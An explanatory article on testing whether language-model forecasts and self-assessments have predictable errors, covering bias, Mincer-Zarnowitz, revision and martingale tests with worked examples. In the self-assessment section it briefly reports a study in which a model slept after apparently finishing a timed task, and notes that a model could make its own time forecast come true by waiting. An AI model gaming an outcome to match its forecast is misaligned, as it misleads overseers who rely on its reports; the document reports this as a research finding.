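# Testing language model forecasts and self-assessments for predictable errors

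## What makes a forecast error predictable

A forecast is an estimate of something that will become known later, such as whether a law will pass, how hot tomorrow will be, or how long a job will take. Every forecaster makes errors, because the future depends partly on things nobody can know yet. Economists who study forecasting therefore judge forecasters by whether anyone could have predicted their errors from what the forecasters already knew. Researchers now apply the same test to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can forecast events in the world and how their own work will turn out.

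*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports a test of ten language models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Each model could take up to 70 steps per task, and after every step the researchers asked it for the probability that it would eventually succeed. For each of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models in the test, the estimates rose further above the actual success rate, on average, as the work went on, although the researchers had expected them to improve as the model got to know the task. Someone who knew nothing about software but had seen the record of earlier runs could have improved the late estimates by lowering them.

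A forecast can also drift predictably toward the truth, and then the reader should adopt the expected revision before the forecaster makes it. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compares the National Blend of Models, a US government forecast that updates hourly, with prices on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on the next day's high. When the two disagree, the official forecast tends to move toward the market, about four times as far as the market moves toward it. Traders had little to learn from these revisions. In Chicago, when the forecast moved by 1°F, the market moved 0.011°F in the 45 minutes before the update and 0.007°F after it.

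### Errors, revisions and the information set

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, e = Y − f, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. For a yes-or-no question, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and f is a probability. A forecast of 70% has an error of +0.3 if the event happens and −0.7 if it does not.

A revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same outcome, r = f₂ − f₁. The economist William Nordhaus used this definition for single-number forecasts, and *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) extends it to forecasts that give a probability distribution.

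A forecaster's information set is everything it knew, or had in front of it, when it made the forecast. An error counts as a fault only if the forecaster could have predicted it from that information. Anyone watching Kalshi can use the weather forecast's drift to improve on it, but that alone doesn't show that the forecast mishandled its inputs, unless they include market prices. The same distinction applies to language models. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) replayed the news of early 2026 to several models day by day and compared some of their forecasts with prices on Polymarket, another prediction market. On the question of who would become Nepal's prime minister, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 moved with the market but slightly later. Goel and colleagues attribute the lag to their news archive, which lacked the social media posts that traders could read. A trader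 might therefore have predicted the model's next move, but the model could not have done so from the articles it had.

### Why the best forecast leaves unpredictable errors

Suppose the forecaster pays a penalty equal to the squared error, (Y − f)². For yes-or-no questions the average of this penalty is the Brier score, where lower is better. Let I stand for the information set. For any forecast that uses only I, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

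E[(Y − f)² | I] = Var(Y | I) + (E[Y | I] − f)²

The first part is the uncertainty that remains given everything in I, and no choice of f can reduce it. The second part is zero only when f = E[Y | I]. This conditional expectation is the average outcome over all the cases that look alike to the forecaster. For a yes-or-no question, it is the probability of yes. A forecast is rational if it equals the conditional expectation.

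Forecast errors can be predictable because some errors are penalized more than others. A contractor who loses more from overruns than from finishing early has good reason to quote more time than the job takes on average, so the errors will lean one way even if the contractor's reasoning is sound. Calling a forecaster irrational because of such errors therefore assumes that the forecaster was trying to report the average outcome.

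Given that assumption, the rest takes a few lines. Since f = E[Y | I], the expected error given I is

E[e | I] = E[Y | I] − f = 0

Now take any quantity Z in the information set, such as last week's error, the size of the latest revision or the number of alarming words in a headline. Once I is fixed, Z is a constant, so

E[eZ] = E[Z · E[e | I]] = 0

Setting Z = 1 gives unbiasedness, which means the errors average zero. Letting Z be any other variable in I gives efficiency, which means the errors are uncorrelated with all the information the forecaster had. Statisticians call this condition orthogonality.

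Revisions follow the same logic. If the later information set I₂ contains everything in the earlier one, I₁, then

E[f₂ | I₁] = E[E[Y | I₂] | I₁] = E[Y | I₁] = f₁

The expected revision to a rational forecast is zero, whatever the forecaster knew at the start. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. A forecaster who expects on Monday to be more confident on Tuesday already has reason to be more confident on Monday.

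The martingale property allows large revisions and long runs in one direction. A forecast that starts at 20% for an event that does happen has to rise, whether in a few large steps or many small ones. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) stresses that one example is rarely enough to tell a justified update from a biased one, which is why the tests need many questions. Errors can also be predictable when revisions are not. A forecaster who answers 90% every day never revises, but if such events happen only half the time, the forecasts are predictably too high.

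The derivation also assumes that the forecaster forgets nothing, and language models can break that condition. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an archive in which the articles available on one date include all those available on earlier dates. But the model chooses its own searches, and in one setting it starts afresh at each date with no notes. It can therefore have less information on a later date than on an earlier one, since it may read a decisive article on Monday and miss it on Tuesday.

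Sorting forecasts by how things turned out can also make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 60% to each of a hundred answers, about forty will be wrong, and all of those will carry a probability above 0.5. Goel and colleagues report that 27.4% of GPT 5.5's wrong final answers carried a probability of at least 0.5, and they read this as significant overconfidence. GPT 5.5 may be overconfident, but this figure cannot establish it. A test for predictable errors has to group forecasts by something the forecaster knew when it made them, such as its stated probability.

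### Accuracy, calibration and efficiency

Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to the outcomes. Calibration means that events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a weak form of efficiency because it requires only that the forecast itself not predict the error. Full efficiency requires that nothing in the information set predict the error.

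Suppose three forecasters work in a town where it rains on 30% of days. A barometer there falls on half of all days. Rain follows on 50% of those days and 10% of the others. The first forecaster can see the barometer but ignores it and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning. The second reads it and forecasts 50% when it falls and 10% when it does not. The third has satellite images that justify 95% on some days and 5% on the rest, but hedges and forecasts 80% and 20% instead.

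| Forecaster | Average squared error | Calibrated | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the barometer, always 30% | 0.21 | Yes | No |
| Reads the barometer, 50% or 10% | 0.17 | Yes | Yes |
| Hedges on satellite images, 80% or 20% | 0.07 | No | No |

The first forecaster's errors average zero overall, but they average +0.2 on days when the barometer falls and −0.2 on other days, so the barometer predicts them. Without a barometer, the same constant 30% forecast would be efficient, because it would ignore no useful information. The hedger is by far the most accurate of the three, but its errors are still predictable, averaging +0.15 when it forecasts 80% and −0.15 when it forecasts 20%. A model can therefore fail a test of rationality even if it tops a forecasting leaderboard, or pass even if it knows very little.

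There is more than one kind of accuracy. In the main research setting of Forecast-Dojo, GPT-5.5 put its highest probability on the right answer more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did (57.7% against 56.4%), but had a worse Brier score (0.564 against 0.554). Researchers also measure discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that turn out true. A model can discriminate well even if it adds twenty percentage points to every estimate.

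### From Muth's markets to language models

*Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961) introduced to economics the idea that forecasts should use information this well. Muth studied markets, such as those for farm goods, where producers must commit before they know the price. He hypothesised that firms' expectations, for the same information set, tend to centre on the prediction of the relevant economic theory. He meant this as a description of what firms expect, and did not assume that businessmen solve equations or agree with one another. He argued that if the theory predicted prices much better than firms did, an insider could profit by holding inventory, running a firm or selling forecasts until firms' expectations matched the theory's predictions. Similar reasoning supports the efficient-markets theory of share prices, which Econlib's economics encyclopedia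 calls one of the earliest applications of rational expectations. In that theory, investors search past prices for patterns, and their trading makes price changes unpredictable.

No such pressure acts on a lone language model answering questions, so its rationality is a matter for testing.

A rational forecast is uncorrelated with its own error, so Var(Y) = Var(f) + Var(e), where Y is the outcome, f the forecast and e the error. Rational forecasts therefore vary less than outcomes whenever any uncertainty remains. Muth used this result to explain why firms' expectations in surveys understated the changes that later took place. People still read this pattern as excessive caution, though it does not by itself show that a forecast is flawed.

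The paper attracted little notice until Robert Lucas and Leonard Rapping published their own work about a decade later, according to the HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought. Economists later tested professional forecasters of inflation and growth by regressing outcomes on forecasts, and forecast errors on forecast revisions.

Muth had already allowed for expectations that give the latest news too much or too little weight. Most of the later argument concerns these two faults. Underreaction means revising a forecast less than the news warrants, so that later errors have the same sign as the revision. Overreaction means revising it too much, so that later errors have the opposite sign.

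In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a language model sees 40 past values of an artificial series and forecasts the next two. It then sees one more value and forecasts again, which yields two forecasts of the same number. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) uses a similar procedure for five rounds, with a design taken from an earlier experiment on people. Suppose each value is on average half the one before, and the latest value is 0. The forecast for two periods ahead should be 0. If the next value is 10, the forecast should rise to 5. If a forecaster raises it to 8 instead, the error after that upward revision will average −3, which is overreaction. If the forecaster raises it only to 2, the error will average +3, which is underreaction.

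Language models suit these tests better than people do in several respects. A survey of economists yields only a few forecasts a year, and nobody controls what the economists read. Ye and colleagues ran 12 models on 797 combinations of event and date, four times each, producing more than 38,000 forecasts in each of their three settings. Goel and colleagues could give several models the same set of poor opening forecasts and observe what each did with them. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) asked models the same question as of two dates, adding a dated news item the second time, for 1,613 pairs of question and news. However, nobody outside the developer can list a model's training data, which is also part of the information set. Ye and colleagues dealt with this by choosing events that came after each model's data cutoff, or after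 its release if the cutoff was unknown.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to Muth's original setting. It placed 15 language models in a simulated asset market with six traders and 50 periods, where the rational price is 60. Some models settled at that price and others produced speculative bubbles, and the behaviour was generally inconsistent with rational expectations. But forecasts in this market help set the price, so a trader surrounded by trend-followers may forecast more accurately by predicting a trend. A departure from 60 is therefore weaker evidence of individual error than a bad forecast of an election, whose outcome doesn't depend on what the model predicts.

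### How researchers obtain a forecast from a model

The simplest way to get a forecast from a language model is to ask for a number. Yuan and colleagues gave the model the date, told it to use no information from after that date, and asked for a score from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"), which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A scale this coarse can completely hide a small change in the model's forecast.

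When a model exposes its internals, researchers can also measure its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or word fragments, called tokens, as it writes. Yuan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer. This average measures the model's certainty about the text it produced, which may differ from the probability of the event. They found neither the average nor the model's stated number clearly better. Stated numbers tended to be cautious, generic values, while token probabilities shifted with details such as the length of the prompt.

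He and colleagues used a second model as a judge. It read the first model's reasoning step by step and scored the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The score at the start was used as the earlier belief and the score at the end as the later one. The scores of the main judge, GPT-4o, correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human readers. That is decent agreement, but a judge still adds its own errors to the measurement. Answers also vary when the same question is simply repeated. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), five runs on one question had a standard deviation of 0.20.

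All these methods also work for self-assessments, in which a model forecasts whether it will succeed at a task, how long the task will take or what it will cost. The difficulty is fixing the information set. Barkan and colleagues wanted models to estimate their chances on short programming tasks before attempting them, so they had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning. Otherwise, a model could have solved the whole task in that reasoning before giving its estimate.

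The forecaster may also influence the outcome. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, found that models mostly overestimate their own running time, so the average error is negative. In a separate experiment, they asked models to work for a set period. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, but in 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts they could classify, it slept after apparently finishing the task. A model that can control when it finishes could make a poor forecast of its own running time come true by waiting.

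## The tests, step by step

Tests of rational forecasting use something the forecaster knows to predict its errors or revisions. They differ in which piece of knowledge they use and whether they need to know the outcome. It helps to run them all on an invented forecaster with a known fault.

### A forecaster that moves only part of the way

Suppose a researcher asks a forecaster many unrelated yes-or-no questions. The forecaster starts at 50% on every question, which is the right probability given the evidence so far. Then each question gets one piece of news, which raises the right probability to 70% for half the questions and lowers it to 30% for the rest. This means that 70% of the events in the first group will happen, and 30% of those in the second. A rational forecaster would move straight to 70% or 30% and stay there.

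This forecaster closes only a fraction g of the gap between its last report and the warranted probability, x, each time the researcher asks:

fₜ = fₜ₋₁ + g(x − fₜ₋₁)

With g = 0.6, good news moves the forecast from 50% to 62%, then to 66.8%, then to 68.7%. Bad news moves it from 50% to 38%, then to 33.2%, then to 31.3%. Economists call this partial adjustment. With g = 1.25, the forecaster overshoots, and good news moves the forecast from 50% up to 75%, down to 68.75%, then up to 70.3%.

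### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

The simplest test checks whether the errors average zero. As a regression, with u for the unpredictable remainder, it is

e = a + u, with the null hypothesis a = 0

If a is positive, the forecasts are too low on average, and if it is negative, they are too high. Economists usually credit the regression on a constant to a 1990 paper by Holden and Peel, but *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969) had already defined bias as the average outcome minus the average forecast.

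The partial adjuster passes this test. After its first report, its errors average +0.08 on questions with good news and −0.08 on questions with bad news, and these cancel out.

Errors can cancel in real data too. In *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?* (2014), Messina, Sinclair and Stekler studied forecasts that US Federal Reserve staff made between 1975 and 2008. For economic growth one to four quarters ahead, the average error did not differ significantly from zero. When they added a variable marking recessions, they found that the staff had overestimated growth in recessions. This may not have been a fault, because the National Bureau of Economic Research dates US recessions only after they have begun, so the staff did not have that variable when they made their forecasts. Messina and colleagues acknowledge that the staff may not have known the state of the economy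 at the time.

The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression puts the forecast on the right-hand side:

Y = a + bf + u, with the null hypothesis a = 0 and b = 1 together

Mincer and Zarnowitz pictured this as a scatter plot of outcomes against forecasts. Perfect forecasts lie on the 45-degree line, and the regression line shows how far imperfect forecasts fall from it on average. If b is below 1, the forecasts are too extreme, so high forecasts tend to be too high and low forecasts too low. If b is above 1, the forecasts are not extreme enough.

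In the example, 70% of events happen where the partial adjuster's first report is 62%, and 30% happen where it is 38%. The slope is therefore

b = (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.62 − 0.38) = 1.67

and the intercept is 0.50 − 1.67 × 0.50 = −0.33. The slope here equals 1/g, so the overshooting forecaster has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.1. Both forecasters fail this test even though their errors average zero, because their regression lines cross the 45-degree line exactly at the average forecast. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) recounts Holden and Peel's general version of the point: an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 are sufficient for unbiasedness, but not necessary.

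In the example, the sluggish forecaster has a slope above 1. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, a set of university lecture notes, reads the slope the other way, treating a value below 1 as underreaction on the ground that outcomes then vary more than expectations. But outcomes also vary more than rational forecasts do, so this extra variation is not evidence of underreaction. A slope above 1 also doesn't prove that a forecaster updates too slowly. The hedger with the satellite images forecast 80% or 20% where 95% or 5% was right, so it has a slope of 1.5 even though it never revised a forecast.

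Mincer and Zarnowitz also used the regression to split the average squared error into parts:

E[e²] = (E[e])² + (1 − b)² Var(f) + (1 − R²) Var(Y)

Here R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the regression explains. The first term comes from the bias, the second comes from the wrong slope, and the last is what would remain after replacing each forecast f with the corrected forecast a + bf. For the partial adjuster's first report, the terms are 0, 0.0064 and 0.21. Its underreaction accounts for only about 3% of its Brier score, so a fault that is obvious in these tests can barely affect a leaderboard score. The correction works perfectly in this case, since −0.33 + 1.67 × 0.62 = 0.70.

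Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the split to forecasts by business economists, mostly for 1953 to 1963. One set of forecasts of US gross national product was too low by $10.8 billion on average. Bias accounted for 39.4% of its mean squared error, and the slope accounted for 5.4%. Another set was too high by only $1.8 billion on average, but its slope was 0.925, and the slope term made up 54.8% of its mean squared error. The standard deviation was 82.3 for that set's forecasts and 76.4 for the outcomes. A rational forecast should vary less than the outcome, so this is consistent with the forecasts being too extreme, though each set covered only eleven years.

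The regression assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) models a decision-maker who reacts to the forecast in a way the forecaster cannot fully predict. In this setting, even a forecaster that does its best makes biased forecasts with predictable errors, and the slope can take a wide range of values, including negative ones. This pattern could arise when a manager reads a gloomy forecast for a project and assigns more staff to it.

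### Adding other things the forecaster knew

A forecaster can pass the Mincer-Zarnowitz test while ignoring useful evidence. To check for this, researchers regress the error on the forecast and on some other piece of known information, W:

e = a + bf + cW + u, with the null hypothesis a = b = c = 0

*Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) uses this form, following a 2006 paper by Swanson and van Dijk. Because the error is on the left-hand side, b is now the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope minus 1, and its rational value is 0. If c is positive, outcomes tend to exceed the forecasts when W is high. Where a high W is a reason to expect a high outcome, a positive c means the forecaster gave W too little weight, and a negative c means it gave W too much.

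The forecaster that ignored its barometer gave a 30% forecast every day, so nobody can estimate a Mincer-Zarnowitz slope for it. The extra variable W can still show that its errors are predictable. If W is 1 on days when the barometer falls and 0 otherwise, regressing the errors on W alone gives c = 0.4, the difference between an average error of +0.2 on those days and −0.2 on the others. For the partial adjuster, W could be +1 for good news and −1 for bad, and c would be 0.08.

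This test can be fair even if the forecaster doesn't know everything, a point that *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces to an exchange among economists in the early 1980s. The difficulty is choosing W. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* tests the median prediction in a Bloomberg survey, using as W an estimate already published by another survey of professional forecasters. For a language model reading a dozen news articles, there are thousands of candidates for W. A researcher who tests twenty irrelevant ones at the 5% significance level should expect about one false positive.

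One natural candidate for W is the forecaster's last error, which gives a test for serial correlation:

eₜ = a + ρeₜ₋₁ + u, with the null hypothesis ρ = 0

A positive ρ means the forecaster repeats its mistakes, like a contractor who keeps underestimating jobs despite earlier overruns. A negative ρ means it overcorrects, so an estimate that is too low tends to precede one that is too high.

This test requires the forecaster to know the last outcome before it makes the next forecast. Economists who forecast growth every quarter usually know it at least roughly, although forecasts with overlapping horizons have correlated errors even when they are rational. A language model that starts afresh on each question usually doesn't know the last outcome, so correlated errors don't show that it misused anything it saw. The partial adjuster passes this test anyway, because the questions are unrelated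 and good news on one doesn't predict the news on the next.

### Testing the revisions

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, moved attention to successive forecasts of the same outcome. He called a forecast weakly efficient if it makes full use of the forecaster's own past forecasts. Weak efficiency requires that past revisions predict neither the later revisions nor the error. The test on revisions is

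rₜ = a + brₜ₋₁ + u, with the null hypothesis a = b = 0

A positive b means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, as if the forecaster were responding to news gradually, while a negative b means that they tend to reverse.

The partial adjuster's b follows from its rule. Let dₜ = x − fₜ be the gap that remains after round t. Since the forecaster closes a fraction g of the gap each time,

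dₜ = (1 − g)dₜ₋₁ and rₜ = g·dₜ₋₁

The next revision closes a fraction g of what is left, so

rₜ₊₁ = g·dₜ = g(1 − g)dₜ₋₁ = (1 − g)rₜ

With g = 0.6, each revision is 0.4 times the one before: 12 points, then 4.8, then 1.92. If fresh news also arrives every round and changes the warranted probability by nₜ₊₁, the rule becomes

rₜ₊₁ = (1 − g)rₜ + g·nₜ₊₁

The news term is unpredictable, so the slope is still 1 − g. If the news is also of the same typical size in every round, the slope equals the correlation between successive revisions (the serial correlation), which is 0.4 when g = 0.6 and −0.25 when g = 1.25. In the second case, if no further news arrives, the revisions are +25, −6.25 and +1.56 points.

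Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of them. This result is a large part of why economists came to expect professional forecasters to underreact.

The error-on-revision regression compares the latest revision with the error that remains:

eₜ = a + brₜ + u, with the null hypothesis a = b = 0

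A positive slope indicates underreaction and a negative slope overreaction. For the partial adjuster, split the error into the part that no forecaster could avoid and the gap:

eₜ = (Y − x) + dₜ

Y − x is unpredictable, because x is the right probability. The gap is proportional to the revision:

dₜ = (1 − g)dₜ₋₁ = [(1 − g)/g]rₜ

The slope is therefore (1 − g)/g. With g = 0.6, the slope is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so a first revision of 12 points leaves the forecast 8 points short. With g = 1.25, the slope is −0.25/1.25 = −0.2, so a first revision of 25 points leaves the forecast 5 points too high.

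Nordhaus's paper already contained the idea that revisions should not predict errors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used the slope b to measure g, the share of the news that forecasters take in each round. Solving b = (1 − g)/g for g gives g = 1/(1 + b), so a slope of 0.67 implies that forecasters take in 60% of the news. They found pervasive evidence that professional forecasters and others, in the United States and elsewhere, take in only part of the news each round. They used averages across forecasters, which can behave differently from any individual forecaster.

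The slope also gives the revision the forecaster should have made, which is (1 + b) times its actual revision. For the partial adjuster that is 1.67 × 12 = 20 points, and for the overshooter it is 0.8 × 25 = 20 points. A slope of −1 means the forecaster should not have revised its forecast, and a slope below −1 means it revised in the wrong direction.

When Messina and colleagues ran this regression on the Federal Reserve forecasts, only a few slopes were significant across all variables and horizons, and all of these were negative, including two for growth. They cite different results from Lahiri and Sheng, who studied growth forecasts for the G-7 countries and found that many of the slopes were negative at long horizons and positive at middle ones.

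A single slope can hide such variation. Frydman and colleagues point out in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis) that Coibion and Gorodnichenko's reading of the slope assumes that the forecasting strategy doesn't change. Suppose a forecaster has g = 0.6 on half its questions and g = 1.25 on the rest, with news of the same size on both. The pooled slope for the first revision is the average of g(1 − g) divided by the average of g², or about −0.04. The forecaster reacts too weakly or too strongly to news on every question, but few samples would be large enough to distinguish its slope from zero.

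### Testing beliefs without outcomes

Many questions that people put to language models have no outcome to check, or none for years. The martingale property still applies to them, because it concerns only the forecaster's successive beliefs. If b₁ is the earlier belief and b₂ the later one, the martingale slope is β in

b₂ − b₁ = α + βb₁ + u, with the null hypothesis β = 0

A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, a pattern He et al. call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to move back toward the middle. He et al. use the slope as their Martingale Score. They chose it over R² because R² also depends on how much beliefs move for unrelated reasons. They also chose it over a model of the update's direction alone, which would ignore the update's size.

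All the example questions open at 50%, so the first revision cannot yield a martingale slope. The next one can. Between the first and second reports, the partial adjuster goes from 62% to 66.8% or from 38% to 33.2%, and the slope is

(0.048 + 0.048) / (0.62 − 0.38) = 0.4

The overshooter's slope is −0.25. These equal the correlations between revisions only because every question started at the same place.

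He and colleagues use only the slope, which misses a drift that is the same everywhere. A forecaster that raises every probability by five points has β = 0, and the violation appears in the intercept α. The slope also depends on the opening belief, not just the update. Suppose a forecaster opens at 90% where 70% is right and at 10% where 30% is right, and then learns the answers. Its beliefs move to averages of 70% and 30% respectively, so the slope is −0.5. A researcher could mistake this for overreaction to news, although only the opening forecasts were wrong.

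Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, built a different test from the same property. Their idea is that a rational person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting more certain. For a belief π in a yes-or-no event they define two quantities over a sequence of reports:

Movement: M = sum of (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²

Uncertainty reduction: R = π₀(1 − π₀) − π_T(1 − π_T)

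Here π₀ is the first belief and π_T the last. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The null hypothesis is E[M] = E[R]. If movement exceeds uncertainty reduction on average, the forecaster revises its forecasts too much for the information it receives. If movement falls short, the forecaster becomes more certain with too little revision.

The proof takes one line of algebra for each step. Write π for the belief now and π′ for the next one. Movement minus uncertainty reduction over the step is

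(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)]

Multiplying out, the π′² terms cancel and leave

2π² − 2ππ′ − π + π′ = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

Now take the expectation given everything the forecaster knows at the time of π. The factor 2π − 1 is then a fixed number, and the martingale property makes E[π′] equal to π, so

E[(2π − 1)(π − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − E[π′]) = 0

Expected movement therefore equals expected uncertainty reduction in every step. Adding up the steps gives E[M] = E[R] for the whole sequence, regardless of the number of steps or the kind of evidence the forecaster receives.

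Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The belief that both will be heads starts at 25%. Half the time, the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0%, and movement is 1/16. Otherwise, the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the opening uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

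In the worked example, a rational forecaster revises once, from 50% to 70%. Its movement is 0.2² = 0.04, and its uncertainty also falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. Over three revisions, the partial adjuster's movement is 0.017 and its uncertainty falls by 0.035, while the overshooter's movement is 0.067 and its uncertainty falls by 0.041.

| Result in the example | g = 0.6 | g = 1 (rational) | g = 1.25 |
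|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error after the first report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mincer-Zarnowitz slope after the first report | 1.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Slope of second revision on first | 0.40 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Error-on-revision slope | 0.67 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Martingale slope, first to second report | 0.40 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Movement over three revisions | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.067 |
| Uncertainty reduction over three revisions | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.041 |

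Augenblick and Rabin note that a martingale satisfies E[h·(πₜ − πₜ₊₁)] = 0 for any quantity h that the forecaster already knows, and each of these belief tests uses a different h. Setting h to the last revision tests for serial correlation in revisions. Setting it to the belief's distance from its average gives the martingale slope, and setting it to 2πₜ − 1 gives the movement test. When beliefs average 50%, the average of M − R over one step is −2 × Var(π) × β, where β is the martingale slope. For the partial adjuster's second revision, that is −2 × 0.0144 × 0.4 = −0.0115.

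Because of the minus sign, researchers pair excess movement with a negative martingale slope when they interpret the two tests together. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply both tests to language models that choose laboratory experiments. After correcting both results for noise in the measured beliefs, they interpret this pair as overreaction, and too little movement with a positive slope as entrenchment. When beliefs average 50%, the two results agree partly automatically, so they should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

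The movement test can sometimes reject rationality from a single question. For a question that opens at 50% and eventually resolves, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's total movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. A swing from 20% to 80% adds 0.36, so eight such swings would exceed that limit. There is no similar lower limit. For example, a politician might start with a 50% chance of winning and win only by avoiding a gaffe on each of the 100 days before the election. If there is no gaffe, a rational belief rises to 100% in tiny steps, and its total movement is about 0.003.

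With many questions, researchers can average M − R and test whether the average is zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise this only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about 176 questions for the partial adjuster's three revisions. They found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction in forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. An algorithm that estimates each team's chance of winning as a baseball game progresses had slightly too little movement. In prices on the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

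A gap of either sign can have more than one cause. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, a forecaster moves too much if it gives its earlier beliefs too little weight or overreacts to a new signal. Giving earlier beliefs too much weight, or the signal too little, makes it move too little. The test also cannot detect an error in any revision that starts from exactly 50%, because 2π − 1 is then zero, so a forecaster that always went from 50% to 75% regardless of the evidence would pass.

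The two belief tests can also miss underreaction when a study records only one update per question. Suppose questions open at a well-founded 70%, and the news then warrants 90% or 50% equally often. With g = 0.6, the forecaster reports 82% or 58%. Those reports average 70%, so the martingale slope is zero, and movement and uncertainty reduction both equal 0.0144. Neither test detects the problem, even though the forecaster underreacts every time. The error-on-revision slope, which requires outcomes, does detect it, at 0.67. Without outcomes, the researcher would have to ask again and see the forecast move further in the same direction, to 86.8% or 53.2%.

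Some kinds of underreaction do show up in a single update. Suppose the forecaster at 70% receives a report that is right three times in four. Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a prior belief with new evidence, gives 87.5% after a report of yes and 43.75% after a report of no. A forecaster that counts the report as half as strong, by taking the square root of its odds ratio, goes to 80.2% or 57.4%. Since reports of yes arrive 60% of the time, its average new belief is 71.1%, which is farther from 50% than where it started. Movement falls short of uncertainty reduction, but by only 0.004. Augenblick and Rabin model underreaction this way, which is why their test responds to it.

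### When the outcome is yes or no

The regressions work the same way when Y can only be 0 or 1, but individual errors are very noisy. Even when 70% is the right forecast, its error has a standard deviation of 0.46. The partial adjuster's first report is off by only 0.08 on average, so the researcher would need about 130 independent questions for its error-on-revision slope to be two standard errors from zero. The variance of the error also changes with the probability, from 0.25 at 50% to 0.0475 at 95%, and the standard errors have to allow for this.

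For yes-or-no questions, the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression checks calibration, but it fits only a straight line. A forecaster that is overconfident near 0% and 100% but underconfident in between can still have a slope close to 1. Sorting the forecasts into bands and comparing each band with how often the events in it happened would reveal these errors.

Overreaction is also limited because forecasts must stay between 0% and 100%. If news warranted a forecast of 95%, the overshooter's rule would move it from 50% to 106%, which is impossible. A forecaster therefore cannot overreact to strong news by a constant proportion, and its measured slope will depend partly on how often the warranted probability is near 0% or 100%.

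Excess movement is easier to test for in probabilities than in forecasts of quantities. A belief of 70% in a yes-or-no event fixes the variance at 0.21, so the researcher can judge whether the movement is too large from the beliefs alone. A forecast of a quantity such as inflation gives only an expected value, and Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values could be the likely result of rational updating under some process. Repeated jumps between 0.01 and 0.99 would be very strange for the probability of an event, but unremarkable for the expected value of a quantity that might be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. Expected movement still equals the expected fall in variance for quantities, but the researcher also has to obtain the forecaster's variance. The tests for serial correlation in revisions and for the martingale slope don't require the variance, so they apply to both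 kinds of forecast.

The mean-error test, the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, both regressions of errors on known information and the error-on-revision regression all need outcomes. The other three need only successive forecasts. Messina and colleagues note that Nordhaus thought tests on revisions could have more statistical power. But a forecaster that never revises passes all three of these tests, however inaccurate its forecasts are.

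### The tests compared

| Test | Data needed | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | One forecast and the outcome per question | Forecasts that are too high or too low on average | Opposite errors that cancel |
| Mincer-Zarnowitz regression | One forecast and the outcome per question | Bias, and forecasts that are too extreme (slope below 1) or too timid (slope above 1) | Useful evidence that the forecaster ignored; whether the fault lies in the opening forecast or the update |
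| Regression of errors on known information | Forecast, outcome and a record of something the forecaster knew | Too much or too little weight on that information | Any information the researcher did not include |
| Serial correlation of errors | Forecasts and outcomes in time order, with feedback to the forecaster | Mistakes that the forecaster repeats or overcorrects | Misreactions to unrelated news on separate questions |
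| Nordhaus's test of revisions | At least three successive forecasts per question; no outcomes | News that enters gradually (positive) or revisions that reverse (negative) | Evidence that the forecaster never uses; faults that leave no later revision |
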